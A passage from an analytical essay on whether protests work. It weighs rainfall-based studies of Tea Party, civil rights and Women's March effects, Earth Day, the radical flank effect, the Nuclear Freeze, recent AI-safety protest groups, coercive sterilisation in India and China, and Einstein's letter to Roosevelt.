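The best check is a placebo test, in which researchers repeat the calculation with rain on days when nobody protested. If rain on those days predicts the election about as well as rain on the day of the protest, something other than the protest explains the result. Placebo tests also help with the problem that neighbouring counties have similar weather, which means 2,700 counties provide far less information than 2,700 independent experiments would.

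### Effects on elections

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with places that had less, allowing for how likely rain was there in April. In the drier places, local Tea Party groups grew stronger and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 congressional elections. An extra 0.1 per cent of the population at a rally raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 percentage points, or about 13 votes per protester. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts.

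The result passes its placebo tests. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict the 2008 vote, and rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 never had as large a combined effect. The rallies also seem to have done more than inform politicians that voters were angry, because the effect on politicians' votes did not fade even once they could have learned this from other sources. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because they brought local activists together. Many Tea Party groups began when strangers met at a rally, and the groups kept meeting and organising until the election.

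Peaceful and violent protests may have opposite effects. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests led by black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near peaceful protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. This estimate comes from comparing similar counties and doesn't use rainfall as a natural experiment, so the protests may have taken place where opinion was already shifting. But the peaceful demonstrations of the Poor People's Campaign in 1968 had no clear effect on congressional elections overall, and in the South they were associated with fewer Democratic votes.

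To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow used rainfall in the week after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. In counties that were at least 90 per cent white, violent protest reduced the Democratic vote that November by about 6 to 8 percentage points in the main estimates. Rain earlier or later in April had no such effect on the vote. Wasow also simulated the election 10,000 times without the 137 violent protests that followed the murder, and Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations. Wasow assumed that violence reduced the Democratic vote by about two points in the affected counties, so the simulations understate the uncertainty of this result.

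Larreboure and González (2021) tried the rainfall method on the march of January 2017 in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, but rain did not predict attendance. They instead used an algorithm to choose among 50 weather measures, and it selected how far the temperature was from normal. Using this measure, they estimated that 1,000 extra protesters in a county increased the vote share of women and minority candidates in 2018 by about 13 percentage points, nearly a third of the average share. The temperature measure had little relation to earlier election results, which gives the estimate some support. But searching through 50 measures is more likely to produce a chance correlation than testing one chosen in advance.

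Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women’s March on Female Political Representation* compares places by their distance from a march. More Republican women ran in primaries near the marches, but this did not lead to more victories. Democratic women won more seats, but their gains did not depend on distance from a march. A national reaction against President Trump would explain this pattern at least as well as the marches do.

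The evidence on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 has a more serious weakness. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios used rainfall to estimate that these protests won votes for the Democrats. But they also found a statistically significant effect of rain on the vote in six of nine placebo periods. The estimated effect of rain in the two weeks from 29 April was nearly as large as in the period from 25 May, when a police officer murdered George Floyd and the protests began. The researchers suggest this is because wet weeks tend to follow wet weeks. That may be right, but because the method finds an effect before the protests began, it can't show that the protests changed the vote.

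Most of these researchers chose a famous protest. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, instead examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the climate. They looked at what changed when each wave began and whether it changed more in counties with more protests. They found that tweets and internet searches about the subject rose sharply but returned to normal within two weeks, and that the effects on opinions, votes and laws were minimal.

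Black Lives Matter was again the exception. It was followed by more support for the Democrats and more legislative activity on racial issues. Size alone can't explain this, since three of the other waves were larger. Gethin and Pons suggest that protests that break rules have more influence than orderly ones. Media coverage was also exceptional, and many people may have reacted more to the video of Floyd's death than to the protests.

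The choice of famous cases and the absence of unpublished results could explain some of the conflict between these studies. Combining the Tea Party and Women's March estimates suggests that a party or group of candidates gains about 12 percentage points for each 1 per cent of the population that protests. If each study had an equally precise but unpublished counterpart that found no effect, the average would fall to about 6 points and could be due to chance. Large peaceful protests can probably win votes, but most seem to produce little more than a brief rise in attention.

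### Earth Day and birth defects

Only one of these natural experiments traces the effects of a protest as far as physical harm. It concerns the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, in which 20 to 25 million Americans, about one in ten, took part. Senator Gaylord Nelson had proposed a day of teaching about the environment, and local organisers added clean-ups, tree planting and marches. In Albion, Michigan, volunteers cleaned a stretch of river that the city then turned into a park. Walt Pomeroy, the student who led them, went on to a career in environmental campaigning.

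The city might have built the park anyway, and Pomeroy might have chosen the same career. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) tested whether Earth Day itself had lasting effects by comparing places where the weather that day was wetter than usual with places where it was drier. Few communities celebrated Earth Day again until 1990, so the researchers could look for the effects of that single day over the following two decades.

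The table shows the differences associated with one standard deviation more rain, about 4 millimetres in most of the data. The last column gives the share of other April days on which rain had an effect at least as large. A low figure means the result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

| Outcome | Period | Effect of more rain | Other days with as large an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to environmental spending, people under 20 in 1970 | 1977–1993 | Up 0.08 standard deviations | 2.4% |
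| The same, all ages | 1977–1993 | No clear effect | 36% |
| Carbon monoxide in the air | 1970–1988 | Up 0.09 standard deviations | 8% |
| Babies born with a defect | 1980–1988 | Up 0.13 standard deviations | 1.2% |

About 1 per cent of babies in the data had a recorded defect, so the last row means roughly one extra case per 800 births. When Hungerman and Moorthy tested this result, they found that rain on the days just before and after Earth Day did not have the same effect, and neither did rain on 22 April in other years. Rain on Earth Day was also unrelated to birth defects between 1969 and 1971, before the event could have changed much. If the difference arose because the wet counties were poorer or less healthy, it should have appeared then too.

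These checks make it hard to blame the weather itself, but they do not show how a rainy Earth Day could have harmed babies a decade later. Hungerman and Moorthy propose that rain reduced participation, which weakened local concern for the environment and led to more pollution. The evidence for each step is weaker than the evidence for the final result.

The researchers had little information on who stayed at home. In a survey of about 1,300 young adults in 1973, only 48 reported joining a demonstration in 1970. The simplest estimate shows no effect of rain on participation, but the others imply that 4 millimetres of rain kept a little under 1 per cent of young people away. It is hard to believe that so few absences increased birth defects by about an eighth. Rain could also have shortened the events or reduced news coverage, which would make a larger effect somewhat more plausible.

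The link to pollution is also uncertain. Of the five pollutants that Hungerman and Moorthy examined, only carbon monoxide increased. They had expected this because carbon monoxide comes largely from local traffic, while the others can drift for hundreds of miles. But if the five tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent significance level is 23 per cent.

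The difference in carbon monoxide did not become significant until five years after Earth Day. Hungerman and Moorthy suggest that this was because the schoolchildren whose views had changed were not yet old enough to drive. By 1975, people who had been under 20 on Earth Day made up about a quarter of all drivers. To account for the whole difference that year, those in places where Earth Day had been dry would have had to cut their emissions by about 30 per cent. This is possible, because cleaner cars were becoming available, but it would be a large response to one day at school.

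The study is fairly good evidence that Earth Day changed some children's attitudes for many years. Its result on birth defects is intriguing, but other researchers should try to reproduce it with better data on participation and pollution before anyone relies on it.

Historians think Earth Day helped bring about national laws such as the Clean Air Act, which reduced pollution in wet and dry counties alike. This may have been its most important effect, but even a perfect comparison between counties would miss it, because they all shared the benefit. Such a comparison would miss a lower risk of nuclear war for the same reason.

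### The radical flank effect

Activists who block roads or damage property can change how the public sees more moderate groups in the same movement. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines introduced the term in the 1980s, after finding that donations to moderate civil rights organisations had increased as black militancy grew. The effect can also harm moderate groups, if people blame the whole movement for what its radicals do.

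Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. Their two online experiments, published in 2022, involved nearly 2,800 people. Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group and a second group from the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, although the moderate group's description was the same. They also saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison. Support did not increase when the second group had radical demands but used ordinary tactics.

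In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people support a movement less after reading about extreme protests, such as blocking a highway. The two findings are compatible, because radicals can make themselves unpopular and still help the moderates. The overall effect on the cause depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart.

In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, had disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose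 from about 50 to 53 per cent.

The study followed the same people, which is better than comparing two separate polls, but it had no comparison group that missed the news. The annual United Nations climate conference had also begun that week, so people who followed environmental news closely would have heard more about both the conference and Just Stop Oil. Supporting Friends of the Earth also affects emissions only indirectly.

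A related group, Insulate Britain, blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked it, and the group said its direct action had failed. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credit Insulate Britain with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes.

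Just Stop Oil announced in 2025 that it would end its direct action because the government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences. Labour had promised this in 2023, the year before it won power. But Labour had its own climate targets and had heard the same demand from many moderate groups, so the promise doesn't show that blocking roads worked. Britain also produces less than 1 per cent of the world's oil, and other countries could replace much of what it leaves in the ground. Parliament had also given the police new powers against disruptive protest, which apply to moderate campaigners too.

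### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the early 1980s is a closer precedent for a movement that fears a global catastrophe. In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put to voters, and President Reagan's military build-up made it seem urgent. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That autumn ten states held referendums on a freeze. Nine approved it, and about 60 per cent of all votes across the ten states were in favour.

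The freeze had less support in Congress. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weakened version in May 1983. Later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. The next year Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. Neither superpower adopted it.

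The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that antinuclear protest pushed Reagan towards negotiation. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. European protesters had made a similar demand, but some American officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it. In 1982 Reagan began to say that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser in 1983, later recalled that the White House had taken the protest campaign seriously because it threatened support in Congress for new weapons.

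The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reached a more limited conclusion in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), which compares several episodes since the 1950s. He found that public activism had made American governments more willing to start arms talks, and that the Freeze campaign helped bring about the talks on long-range weapons that began in June 1982.

David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) emphasises how politicians absorbed the nuclear freeze campaign. Members of Congress could satisfy voters with a symbolic resolution and go on funding weapons. Once Reagan was talking about arms control, many supporters felt less need to march. Any movement that measures its success by what leaders say faces this danger.

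Sceptics credit the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles to causes other than the protest campaign. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), shows that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons long before the campaign began. Many conservatives think the American arms build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. The talks of the early 1980s produced no agreement, and Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983. By the time Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty, the mass campaign had largely faded.

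These explanations concern different events, so several of them can be right. The Freeze campaign helps explain why a president who distrusted arms control was negotiating by 1982. Gorbachev's rise to power is a much better explanation of why the negotiations succeeded five years later. The treaty destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, some of which could have hit their targets within about ten minutes, so it gave leaders more time to check a false alarm like the one Petrov faced. The campaign deserves some credit for this if the earlier talks made the treaty easier to reach, but probably only a small share.

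### Protests against AI

Until recently the AI safety movement worked almost entirely through research and lobbying. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to make them safe. It forbids its members from breaking the law. Stop AI, an American group, wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Both groups condemned violence in late 2025, after an activist's alleged threat led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices.

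Few people have attended these protests. In June 2025, about 60 joined a PauseAI demonstration outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

Some activists have therefore tried tactics that need only a few people. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI began a roughly month-long hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that activists have to come back every day and be annoying. The strikes attracted press coverage, but no company stopped developing AI because of them.

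ControlAI, a British campaign group, has sponsored YouTube videos that encourage viewers to write to their representatives. It also briefs politicians, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The other side has more money. Leading the Future, a network of American political committees that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, started in August 2025 with over $100 million.

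Public attention to AI risk then rose sharply in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The trigger was researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his warning that AI could cause human extinction, rather than a protest. After most of the protest waves that Gethin and Pons studied, online interest disappeared within two weeks. The size of such a surge therefore matters less than whether campaigners have a specific proposal ready while it lasts.

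Polls suggest that many people would be sympathetic. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for this position, and people who had never considered the question may have agreed because it sounds cautious. Such polls don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction was the least persuasive theme.

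### Whether to build a mass movement

Supporters of a mass movement argue that influence through insiders is fragile, since Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, and that AI companies can outspend safety groups on lobbying. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that a pause is already popular and that campaigners need to turn that support into action. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab notes that very different groups in the climate movement work towards one goal, slowing the rise in temperature. The groups worried about AI, such as screenwriters, people who live near data centres and researchers who fear extinction, have no such common goal.

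Critics fear that a broad coalition would change the movement's demands. The writer Anton Leicht expects simplistic slogans to take over such a movement and lead to unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, says that safety researchers and other opponents of AI disagree about the facts on some issues, such as how much water data centres use. A government could respond to a large anti-AI movement by restricting that water use, which would do almost nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

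Polarisation is another danger. Climate policy in the United States now divides the parties, and a new president can reverse it. De Simone wants to avoid polarisation "at all costs", and PauseAI US tries to appeal to both parties. The Tea Party study shows why this is difficult. The Tea Party's rallies were effective partly because one party was ready to take up the movement's demands and its votes. A movement that belongs to neither party is harder for either to reject, but it has no party that will automatically act for it.

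Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which quickly won over the British public although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. But Parliament banned the slave trade only in 1807, twenty years after campaigners formed their committee, and slavery continued for about three more decades. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years would need a campaign to change policy much faster.

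Most of the evidence on elections does not apply to AI protests at their present size. At the Tea Party's rate of about 13 votes per protester, a demonstration of 60 people would move fewer than 800 votes, and there is no obvious party for those votes to go to. Earth Day's supposed effect on pollution does not apply either, because millions of drivers could each pollute a little less, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI, and their customers have no similar way of making it safer.

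The finding that rallies create organisations is more useful. A protest of 60 people may be worthwhile if ten of them then meet their representatives every month, regardless of press coverage. The backlash against violence probably applies to small movements too, perhaps more strongly, because most people could first hear of the cause through one violent member. A positive radical flank effect is less likely, because it requires a moderate group that the public can distinguish from the radicals, and few people have heard of any AI safety organisation.

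The Freeze campaign shows that a technical demand can win referendums if ordinary voters understand it. "Stop building nuclear weapons" was also partly verifiable, because the other side could watch test sites and missile silos. "Pause AI" is just as short, but supporters would have to specify which training runs must stop, who would check, and when development could resume. If they leave this open, legislators can pass a resolution in favour of caution while continuing to fund development, as Congress did in 1983.

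There are too few AI protests to measure their effect by comparing places where it rained with places where it stayed dry, but campaigners could run an experiment. They could list a hundred similar electoral districts, use advertisements and volunteer visits in fifty chosen at random, and do nothing in the rest. A year later, researchers who do not know which districts were chosen could compare what the representatives have said, proposed and voted for. The result would show whether public campaigning changes what politicians do about AI, which nobody has yet established.

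## Harm done by measures against a predicted catastrophe

A campaign that changes what governments do can still cause great harm, because the danger may be smaller than campaigners think and officials may respond to it cruelly. Both problems arose in the campaign against overpopulation. From the 1950s to the 1980s, its supporters in foundations, universities and governments tried to prevent mass famine by lowering birth rates in poor countries. India and China, the two largest, sterilised tens of millions of people, many against their will.

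### What the two best-known books predicted

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. According to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, it sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on the *Tonight Show* more than 20 times. He became the first president of Zero Population Growth, an advocacy group.

Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes the prologue to Ehrlich's book. Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever crash programmes anyone began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He presented the scenarios later in the book only as possible futures, but he made this forecast without any such qualification.

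Famines in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, killed a few million people, while the world's death rate fell. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) puts famine deaths in the 2010s at 1.1 million, when the world had about twice as many people as in 1968. Farmers in India and other countries had started planting high-yielding wheat and rice, which breeders had been working on since the 1940s. Ehrlich's defenders can't easily say that his warning prevented the famines he predicted, because he had written that it was too late to prevent them.

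Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. They built a computer model that linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources, and ran it under different assumptions. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would then probably fall suddenly. When they assumed that families had two children on average and that industry stopped growing, the model produced no collapse.

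In *Palladium*, Landau-Taylor also counted *The Limits to Growth* among the failed prophecies. Food, metals and fuels have become more abundant since 1972, but the hundred years the book covered aren't over, and it described only what would happen if nothing changed. Readers who forget that condition mistake such a statement for a forecast, as later happened in China with a much simpler model.

Birth rates fell almost everywhere, mostly without force. Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have a little over two today. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, describes governments in Asia and Europe that now want people to have more children.

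### From foundations to governments

The fear of overpopulation was much older than Ehrlich's book. The history magazine *Origins* recounts that in 1888 the British viceroy of India blamed the threat of famine on the number of children Indians had, although India's population wasn't growing unusually fast. The historian Matthew Connelly describes in *Fatal Misconception* (2008) how such fears led to an international programme after the Second World War. John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council in 1952, and the Ford Foundation paid for research and advisers in India. Some early supporters worried less about hunger than about who was having children. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* quotes the historian Gyan Prakash on their fear that the "poorest and the least capable" would outnumber everyone else.

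When drought struck India in the mid-1960s, President Johnson released American grain in small shipments while pressing the Indian government to reform farming and promote birth control. India set targets for sterilisations and contraceptive coils (IUDs) and paid people to accept them. The United Nations opened a population fund in 1969, and the World Bank made its first population loan in 1970. Connelly mainly criticises the people who ran these programmes for answering to one another and to their donors, but not to the families whose births they wanted to prevent.

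India had a national family planning programme from 1952 and sterilisation targets before Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* was published in 1968. These dates don't support the claim in Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* that Ehrlich's book "triggered a wave of repression around the world". But Ehrlich did help to make force respectable. He wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead with a proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children, and should have sent helicopters and doctors, which he called "coercion in a good cause".

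### Sterilisation in India

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, just after a court convicted her of breaking election law. According to EBSCO, her government suspended civil liberties, arrested tens of thousands of people, cancelled elections and censored the press. In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a new population policy. He said it was not practical to wait for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate, because "the time factor is so pressing".

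The prime minister's son Sanjay, who held no government office, pushed officials to sterilise as many people as they could. Some states stopped paying teachers and other employees who didn't bring in enough people for the operation. The table shows results for 1976–77 from the Shah Commission, an inquiry set up by the next government, as reproduced in *Data on Sterilization* (2025) by India's Ministry of Home Affairs.

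| Place | Target | Sterilisations | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114% |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |

The national total of sterilisations rose from 2.6 million to 8.1 million in a year. The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people. Nobody counted how many people consented, but it is hard to believe that the number of willing people tripled so quickly, or that Delhi had nearly five times as many as officials had planned for.

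In March 1977 Gandhi finally held an election, and voters overwhelmingly rejected her government, as The Luminary recounts. The number of sterilisations fell below a million the following year. The campaign probably set back its own cause, because it had made many people distrust family planning of any kind.

India's leaders had their own reasons for promoting sterilisation. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), which draws on the commission's archive, argues that they saw it as a technical fix for poverty. But their reasons are hard to separate from foreign influence. The belief that a poor country must lower its birth rate before its economy can grow owed a good deal to a 1958 book about India by two American economists, Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover. The Population Council drew up a list of people in Asia who should receive a copy. Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank,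 visited India during the sterilisation campaign and praised the government's determination.

### A missile scientist's projections

China's leaders had also worried about population for decades. *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (White, 2016) describes how Mao Zedong suggested in 1957 that the state plan births as it planned production. By the early 1970s, local officials received quotas for babies as well as for grain and steel. The "later, longer, fewer" campaign told people to marry late, wait years between births, and have at most two children in the cities or three in the countryside.

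China's birth planning campaign was already coercive in the 1970s, before the one-child policy began. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, report that birth planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those who became pregnant without permission until they had abortions. Fertility fell from nearly six births per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade.

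The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has tried to explain why the government then went further. Her account, in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) and the book *Just One Child* (2008), centres on Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the mathematics of controlling machines. In 1975 Song visited a Dutch university, where the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder took him for a beer and described a paper on population planning. Waning tells the story from Olsder's side in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*. The paper, inspired by the Club of Rome, concerned an imaginary island that nobody enters or leaves. The problem was to find the birth rate that would bring the islanders from their present mix of ages to a desired one in the shortest time.

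Engineers solve the same kind of problem when they steer a missile to a target. In the island model, the planner controls the birth rate within limits. The model leaves out how many children people want and what officials would have to do to stop them from having more than planned.

Song applied methods of this kind to China, and Greenhalgh argues that he persuaded the leadership that one child per couple was "the only way out". He had few rivals because Mao's government had nearly destroyed demography and sociology but had protected the scientists who built its weapons. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a provincial Communist Party school, proposed a limit of two children at a conference in Chengdu in 1979. Nobody there spoke for or against it, according to Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*. Liang told Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a century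 of population figures within an hour, at a time when hardly anyone else had a computer.

Song and a colleague projected in 1980 that China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050 if women went on having three children each. Another widely quoted figure was about 4.2 billion by 2080. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children each, so with three children each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before, and the population roughly quadruples over four generations, or about a century. China had almost a billion people in 1980, which gives about four billion in 2080. The projections depend almost entirely on assuming that fertility would stay at three for a hundred years, even though it had halved in the previous decade.

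The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022), a blog post that defends *The Limits to Growth*, objects that Song only extrapolated a trend and did not model the world economy. It also doubts that he attended a 1978 conference in Helsinki where Greenhalgh thinks he absorbed Western ideas, but Olsder remembers meeting him there. The blog is right that Song did not copy the Club of Rome's model, but he borrowed from European researchers who shared the Club's concerns.

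In September 1980 China's leadership announced the one-child policy in an open letter to party members. Officials whose careers depended on meeting quotas enforced it. In 1983 doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. Some rural families, who relied on sons for support in old age, killed newborn girls. From 1984 the government let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

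### Would it have happened anyway?

China's leaders were considering a one-child limit in 1978, before they had seen Song's projections. Deng Xiaoping wanted income per person to rise as fast as possible, and fewer people meant a higher average. A commentary in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) says a vice premier, Chen Muhua, proposed the policy in 1979, and that the projection of more than 4 billion people was decisive a year later. Olsder believes China would have adopted the policy without his paper, though perhaps at another time or in another form. The dates support this belief, although he has an obvious motive for holding it.

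Song's projections probably did more to make the policy strict than to bring about birth limits. The realistic alternative was a plan like Liang's. John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated in 1985 that two widely spaced children per couple would have kept China below its official ceiling of 1.2 billion people in 2000. The limit would still have been compulsory, but officials would have forced far fewer women to end pregnancies. From 1985, the government allowed two children per couple in the rural county of Yicheng, whose population grew more slowly than the country's.

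Researchers disagree about how many births China's restrictions prevented. The government's figure is 400 million. Whyte and colleagues call it "entirely bogus", because officials assumed that the birth rate would otherwise have fallen very slowly, when it fell much faster in 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970. But Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, used the same 16 countries to estimate that China would have had 520 million more people in 2015 without any restrictions. A comparison with Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy, gave 360 million. Whyte and colleagues think such comparisons exaggerate the effect, because China's economy grew faster and economic growth lowers fertility. Goodkind replies that Chinese fertility became very low two or three decades earlier than incomes would predict.

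The disagreement matters less for the original warning, because even the higher estimate implies a population well short of Song's projection for 2050. Goodkind expects the difference to double by 2060, which on that estimate means China would have about 2.3 billion people without restrictions. A larger population would not necessarily have gone hungry, either. China's grain harvest rose by about a third between 1978 and 1984, as the government let families farm for themselves.

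Other countries lowered fertility without such force. Whyte and colleagues point to China's East Asian neighbours, which combined economic growth with voluntary programmes. Better evidence comes from Matlab, a poor rural area of Bangladesh. From 1977, health workers in about half the villages visited married women at home and offered them a choice of contraceptives. The other villages had only the ordinary government service. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that by 1996 women in the visited villages had about 15 per cent fewer children, and that they and their children were healthier. The population movement helped pay for programmes like this one, so its record includes benefits as well as the abuses.

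### How an emergency makes coercion look reasonable

Almost any measure can seem justified if the predicted disaster is large enough. Suppose an official believes that 300 million people will starve, and that a sterilisation campaign would reduce the number by 1 per cent. The campaign then seems to save three million lives, and 1,774 deaths from the operations seem few by comparison. But the harm is certain, and the campaign saves nobody if no famine is coming.

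The calculation also compares coercion with doing nothing. If free contraceptives and schools for girls could prevent nine-tenths of the same deaths, only the remaining tenth would count in favour of force. A short deadline rules out this alternative, because schools take decades to affect birth rates. Karan Singh made this argument, although two years earlier, at a United Nations conference in Bucharest, he had said that development was the best contraceptive. The survey by Billet and colleagues suggests that the pattern is common, since people who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme action.

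Precise projections then made it hard to object. Salvo's *China Bound* mentions Liang's 1979 warnings about peasants and old age. They proved much more accurate than Song's predictions, but Liang had no comparable calculations to support them. A villager who needed a son knew something important about how the policy would work but had no way to put it into the model.

Compulsion against a predicted danger is sometimes justified. Governments forced companies to stop making CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering. But chemists had measured the damage by then, and the companies could sell substitutes and had lawyers and lobbyists to defend their interests. Sterilised women could rarely have the operation reversed, and they had no say in the decision.

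Neither India nor China gave people an effective right to refuse or let independent experts and journalists challenge its policy freely. India restored elections after 21 months, and its campaign ended then, but Chinese citizens could not vote their government out. *Can China Afford to Continue Its One-Child Policy?* (Wang 2005) describes the policy as an emergency measure when it began, but it lasted for 35 years. *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai 2016) argues that it should have ended at least a decade earlier. Coercion also made the evidence leaders needed to reconsider the policy less reliable, because parents and officials hid births to escape punishment.

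Foreign donors could have made consent a condition of their support. Instead, in 1983, the United Nations gave its first population awards to Indira Gandhi and to Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's birth planning. The economist Theodore Schultz, who had advised on the awards, protested. In 1994, at a conference in Cairo, 179 governments finally agreed that family planning should depend on free and informed choice, and that officials should not have quotas of people to recruit.

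## When a warning speeds up the technology it warns about

People who warn about a new technology can increase the danger they warn about. Anyone who says a machine could destroy the world is also saying that it would be extremely powerful. Some listeners will want to build it, and others will fear that a rival is already doing so. The campaign against overpopulation didn't increase the danger it warned about, though the measures it promoted harmed people.

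### The letter to Roosevelt

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces it. Einstein wrote that scientists would probably soon achieve a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, and that a single bomb using this reaction, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and asked the government to secure a supply of uranium and speed up research. The outbreak of war delayed the letter's delivery until 11 October, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*.

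Accounts differ on how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it "vital", because Roosevelt quickly set up a committee on uranium. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a piece republished by Gizmodo, considers it less central than people think. The committee began with only $6,000 for research. A second push came from Britain, where the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out that a bomb was practical. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* credits the British committee that followed up their idea with significant influence on the American programme in 1941.

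The United States might have built the bomb without Einstein's letter, but Frisch and Peierls also wrote their memorandum because they feared that German scientists were thinking along the same lines. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. Einstein later said that if he had known this, he would have "never lifted a finger".

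Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the American atomic bomb project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

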